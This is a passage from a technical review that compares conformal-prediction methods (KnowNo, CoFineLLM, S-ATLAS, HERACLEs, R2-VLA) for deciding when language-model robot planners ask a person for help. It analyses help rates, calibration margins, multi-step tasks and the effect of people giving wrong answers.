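Ren and colleagues did not include random asking among KnowNo's baselines, but its success rate can be estimated from their kitchen results. Without help, the robot chose a right plan in 62% of tasks. Suppose it asked for help in a random 67% of tasks, which was KnowNo's help rate, and showed all five options each time. A truthful person would always choose a right option from that list, because it includes "an option not listed here". The robot would then be right in 67% + 33% × 0.62 = 87% of tasks, the same rate as KnowNo.

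By this measure, KnowNo's requests in the kitchen were no better targeted than random requests. KnowNo listed about 2.8 options on average instead of five, but the shorter lists sometimes left out the right action, and those requests achieved nothing.

In the two-armed setup, the robot asked for help in 92% of tasks and succeeded in 84%. It acted alone in only 8% of tasks, so at least half of its failures came after it had interrupted someone.

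A builder could recover many of these failures by letting the person reject the menu and name the action they want, even when "not listed" isn't an option. In the two-armed setup, this would have raised success to at least 92% without more help requests, assuming the person answered correctly. The user could then choose a lower target and still get the success they wanted. The conformal guarantee doesn't include these recoveries, because a case is covered only if the set contains the right action. The builder would therefore have to measure success on complete runs.

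### The margin for a small calibration set

The basic guarantee holds on average over all possible calibration sets. With 400 cases and an 85% target, nearly half of those sets would give a planner whose true coverage is slightly below 85%. A user who calibrates once and then keeps the robot for a year relies on only one set. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate at a stricter level, so that 99% of sets give at least the requested coverage.

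With N calibration cases, the threshold is the v-th lowest true-option score, where v is ⌊(N+1)ε̂⌋ and ε̂ is the stricter allowance. Across possible draws of the calibration set, the true coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters N + 1 − v and v. The planner needs the largest v for which the 1st percentile of that distribution is at least the target.

The same condition is easier to compute with the binomial distribution. For an 85% target, v is the largest number for which the probability of v − 1 or fewer misses in N cases is at most 1% when the true miss rate is exactly 15%. With 400 cases, that limit is 43 or fewer misses, so v is 44, ε̂ is 44/401 or 11.0%, and the planner calibrates at 89.0%.

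| Calibration cases | Level for an 85% target | Level for a 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.1% | 99.0% |
| 200 | 90.5% | 98.0% |
| 400 | 89.0% | 97.3% |
| 1,000 | 87.6% | 96.5% |

With 100 cases and a 95% target, the threshold is the lowest score in the calibration set. Some targets are out of reach without more cases, and 99% assurance of 99% coverage takes at least 459. A set of 400 is too small even with the lowest score as the threshold, because if the true miss rate were 1%, the set would contain no misses 1.8% of the time, which is more than the 1% allowed.

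CoFineLLM's published thresholds include no such margin, so its results allow a rough estimate of how much the margin would increase help requests. If requests rose evenly between the 85% and 90% targets, raising the target from 85% to 89% would increase the share of missions with a request from 7.8% to about 25%.

Labelling more cases lets the planner calibrate closer to its target. At Ren and colleagues' labelling speed, another 600 single-step cases would take a little over two hours and lower the calibration level for an 85% target to 87.6%. Alternatively, the user can accept 90% assurance instead of 99%, in which case the planner would calibrate at 87.3% with 400 cases.

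### Longer tasks

A success target for a whole task requires higher reliability at each step. If steps fail independently, a robot that must complete 85% of five-step tasks has to include the right action in its prediction set at 0.85^(1/5), or 96.8%, of steps. The figure is 94.7% for three-step tasks and 98.4% for ten-step tasks. Higher coverage requires a lower confidence threshold for including actions, so a robot with longer tasks asks for help more often at each step and also has more steps at which to ask.

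KnowNo computes its threshold from the lowest-scoring step of each calibration task, so it doesn't assume that steps are independent. A task's lowest score reaches the threshold exactly when every step's score does, so the planner can apply the threshold one step at a time, without knowing future steps, and get the same result as judging the whole sequence at once.

Setting the target for the whole task helps when difficult steps occur together. Suppose 15% of five-step tasks are difficult at every step and the rest are easy throughout. Covering the easy tasks is enough to meet an 85% target, even though coverage at each step is only 85%. A planner that divided the 15% error allowance equally among the five steps would aim for 97% coverage at each and ask for more help than necessary. Ren and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier robot-safety methods that add up the error probabilities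 of separate steps.

The food-sorting trials tested the worst-step rule on a robot arm. The arm sorted three items for a simulated person who liked healthy food, such as eggs and fruit, and disliked doughnuts and sweets. The prompt included only some of these preferences, so the robot had to ask about some items or guess. The success target was 75%, and the two methods that could ask for help ran for 50 trials each.

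| Method | Correct plans | Steps with a request | Trials with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 58% | 92% |
| Cumulative sets | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Never ask | 41% | 0% | 0% |

If KnowNo's requests were independent from step to step, the share of trials with at least one would be 1 − 0.42³, or about 93%, very close to the measured 92%. For cumulative sets, the same calculation gives 98%.

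How much KnowNo reduces the burden on a person therefore depends on what that person finds burdensome. KnowNo asked about 1.7 questions per trial, about a fifth fewer than the 2.2 asked with cumulative sets. But someone who has to walk over to the robot whenever it needs help would still have made the trip in 46 of 50 trials with KnowNo, compared with all 50 with cumulative sets. A robot that collects its questions and asks them together might help that person more than better confidence scores would.

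### When the person gives a wrong answer

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people always answer correctly. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future work account for human error.

Suppose people choose wrongly in a share e of the requests they answer, and the robot asks in a share h of tasks. Nothing changes when the robot acts alone. When it asks and the right action is on the menu, the person now spoils a share e of those tasks. Success can therefore fall to

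1 − ε − e × h.

If the success target is 85% and people answer 5% of questions wrongly, KnowNo's 67% help rate in the kitchen would lower the guaranteed success rate to 81.7%. GPT-3.5's 86% help rate would lower it to 80.7%. Poor confidence scores therefore add questions and, unless people always answer correctly, also reduce success.

Asking for help improves success only if the robot is more likely to be wrong on its own than the person is. When the instruction is clear and the robot's top option is right, asking can only do harm.

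This can reverse the ranking of the targets. The next table applies the reasoning to CoFineLLM, assuming for simplicity that each interrupted mission has one chance of going wrong because of a bad answer.

| Target | Success with perfect answers | Success if 2% of interrupted missions get a bad answer | Success if 5% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 97.0% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| 90% | 97.6% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
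| 95% | 98.7% | 97.7% | 96.2% |
| 96% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.9% |

When bad answers spoil 2% of interrupted missions, the strictest target still gives the best success rate, but at 5% it gives the worst. The 85% and 96% targets give the same success rate at about 3.7%. The agent can recover from some grid-world mistakes by turning back after a wrong turn, but missions with several requests have several chances to go wrong.

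In longer tasks, a wrong answer also violates the calibration's assumption that all earlier actions were correct. The robot may then face situations that the calibration set didn't contain, and the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

The guarantee is even stricter for multi-step tasks with several acceptable actions. KnowNo ranks the menu by score, and the guarantee assumes that the person chooses the highest-ranked acceptable action, because calibration followed the same rule. Someone who would be happy with either of two sodas but picks the lower-ranked one breaks this assumption, even though they have made no mistake in the ordinary sense.

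A builder can estimate e by having people answer questions with known answers, including some at the end of a long session. If the error rate climbs with the number of questions, that is another reason to choose a lower target.

### Trying a teammate or a symbolic planner first

Some planners try alternatives before asking a person for help. *Safe Task Planning for Language-Instructed Multi-Robot Systems using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) presents S-ATLAS, a planner for teams of robots. The robots choose their next actions in turn, and each robot's language model receives the choices made before it. If a robot's prediction set contains several actions, that robot generates a new order and the whole team chooses again. The robot asks a person for help only after a set number of attempts have failed.

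In one test mission, three robots had to move several objects, including a bottle of water shut inside a fridge. The first robot's set contained two actions, going to the bottle and going to the fridge. When another robot went first, its set contained only going to the fridge, and nobody had to answer a question.

Wang and colleagues chose five missions in which the sets had held several actions and tried one reordering in each. This removed the uncertainty in two of them. They warn that a new order changes little in the prompt and won't always help. Reordering could also lead a robot to make a mistake when it would otherwise have asked a useful question. The robots keep a new order because its sets are small, but a set can be small because it no longer contains the right action.

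The main experiments ran without reordering, so they don't test this concern. They covered 110 household missions for teams of 1 to 15 robots, with 28 possible actions per decision. The help rates below are shares of individual robot decisions.

| Model | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 25% | 40% |

With GPT-3.5, missions succeeded 94.6% of the time at the 90% target and 96.6% at the 95% target. Even a low help-request rate per decision can affect many missions, because a team makes many decisions. Three robots taking eight steps each make 24 decisions, and if each decision had an independent 4.4% chance of leading to a help request, about two-thirds of missions would include at least one. All three models date from 2024 or earlier.

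Giving each robot its own decision saved far more help requests than reordering could. Wang and colleagues compared S-ATLAS with a planner that treats two robots as one and chooses among all 784 combinations of their actions. At a 90% target with Llama-3-8B, S-ATLAS requested help in 8% of decisions and the joint planner in 30%. S-ATLAS makes two decisions for each one the joint planner makes, but even if its requests never fell in the same step, it would have requested help in only 16% of steps. With Llama-2-7B, the rates per decision were 29% and 88%, so S-ATLAS also requested help less often per step.

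*Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) presents HERACLEs, a system in which the user writes each sub-task in ordinary language and links the sub-tasks with a logical formula that specifies what must happen and in what order. A symbolic planner, a program that uses formal rules to work out valid orders for the sub-tasks, picks the next one, and a language model chooses the robot's actions.

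In the paper's example, the robot must deliver either a drink or an apple before it delivers a pen. The symbolic planner begins with the drink. The language model's prediction set contains two places to go, so the robot requests a different sub-task and gets the apple. If the formula allowed no alternative, the robot would ask the user.

HERACLEs needed significantly less help than KnowNo for the same mission success rate. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to dividing missions into small sub-tasks, which language models handle better, so the alternative sub-tasks may explain little of it. Getting this reduction also takes some work in advance, because the user has to write the formula.

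Neither system can discover an unstated preference. If the user says "the drawer" and there are two, a teammate has no more information than the first robot about which one the user meant. Switching to the apple is acceptable only because the user already said either item would do.

### Choosing the threshold from complete runs

CoFineLLM's high success rates suggest that choosing the threshold based on the outcomes of complete missions could also reduce requests. R2-VLA does this by picking the threshold with the fewest requests among those whose failure counts pass its statistical test.

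The same test applies to CoFineLLM's four thresholds. Suppose the user wants at least 95% success and accepts a 5% risk that the test approves a bad threshold. With four thresholds, each must pass at a quarter of that risk, or 0.0125. The failure counts below come from the published averages over three runs, rounded to whole missions.

| Threshold computed for | Failures in 400 missions | Probability of so few if 5% fail | Missions with a request |
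|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 12 | 0.036 | 7.8% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.009 | 29.7% |
| 95% | 5 | Below 0.001 | 50.2% |
| 96% | 4 | Below 0.001 | 61.7% |

The thresholds for 90%, 95% and 96% pass, and the one for 90% has the fewest requests. With it, the user would get statistical assurance of 95% success with requests in 30% of missions instead of 50%. The 85% threshold narrowly fails for lack of evidence. If it had the same failure rate over 700 missions, it would pass, and requests would fall to 7.8% of missions.

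Results from complete runs reflect everything that affects the outcome, including alternative routes to the goal, failed grasps, menus that the person rejects and wrong answers. This matters for R2-VLA because its helper is a trained model that can make mistakes. The system met its success target in 11 of the 12 combinations of three robot models and four groups of simulated tasks, and reached 78.9% against a target of 80% in the other.

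| Robot model | Success without help | Success with R2-VLA | Help rate (per decision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 68.6% | 33.3% |
| π0-FAST | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% |

These rates are averages over the four groups. The model with the highest success rate without help also had the highest help-request rate, probably because its success targets were higher (80% for most groups, compared with 65% for MiniVLA). A person would find any of these rates tiring, since the robot makes many decisions per task.

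The quality of the uncertainty score still matters under this kind of calibration. On π0-FAST, R2-VLA's learned score triggered help requests at 49.0% of decisions. A score based on the spread of the model's action probabilities triggered them at 59.1%, and success was slightly lower, at 70.2%.

Calibrating on complete runs takes much more work than scoring labelled cases. KnowNo can compute the threshold for any target from the same 400 scores. R2-VLA has to run every calibration task again at every threshold, because one different action early in a task changes all the situations that follow. Testing ten thresholds on 200 calibration tasks takes 2,000 runs per group. This is feasible in a simulator but probably not on a physical robot with a person answering its questions, so a builder working with real people would have to test only one or two thresholds.

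R2-VLA also reuses the answers by adding each expert correction to the demonstrations that the robot retrieves. Over successive rounds, its success rate rose and its help rate fell. The old threshold isn't guaranteed to meet the target after an update, because new demonstrations change both the robot's actions and its uncertainty scores. The system therefore recalibrates on fresh tasks after every round. In a home, someone would have to supply those tasks and answer the robot's questions during them, so frequent updates could take up more of the household's time than they save.
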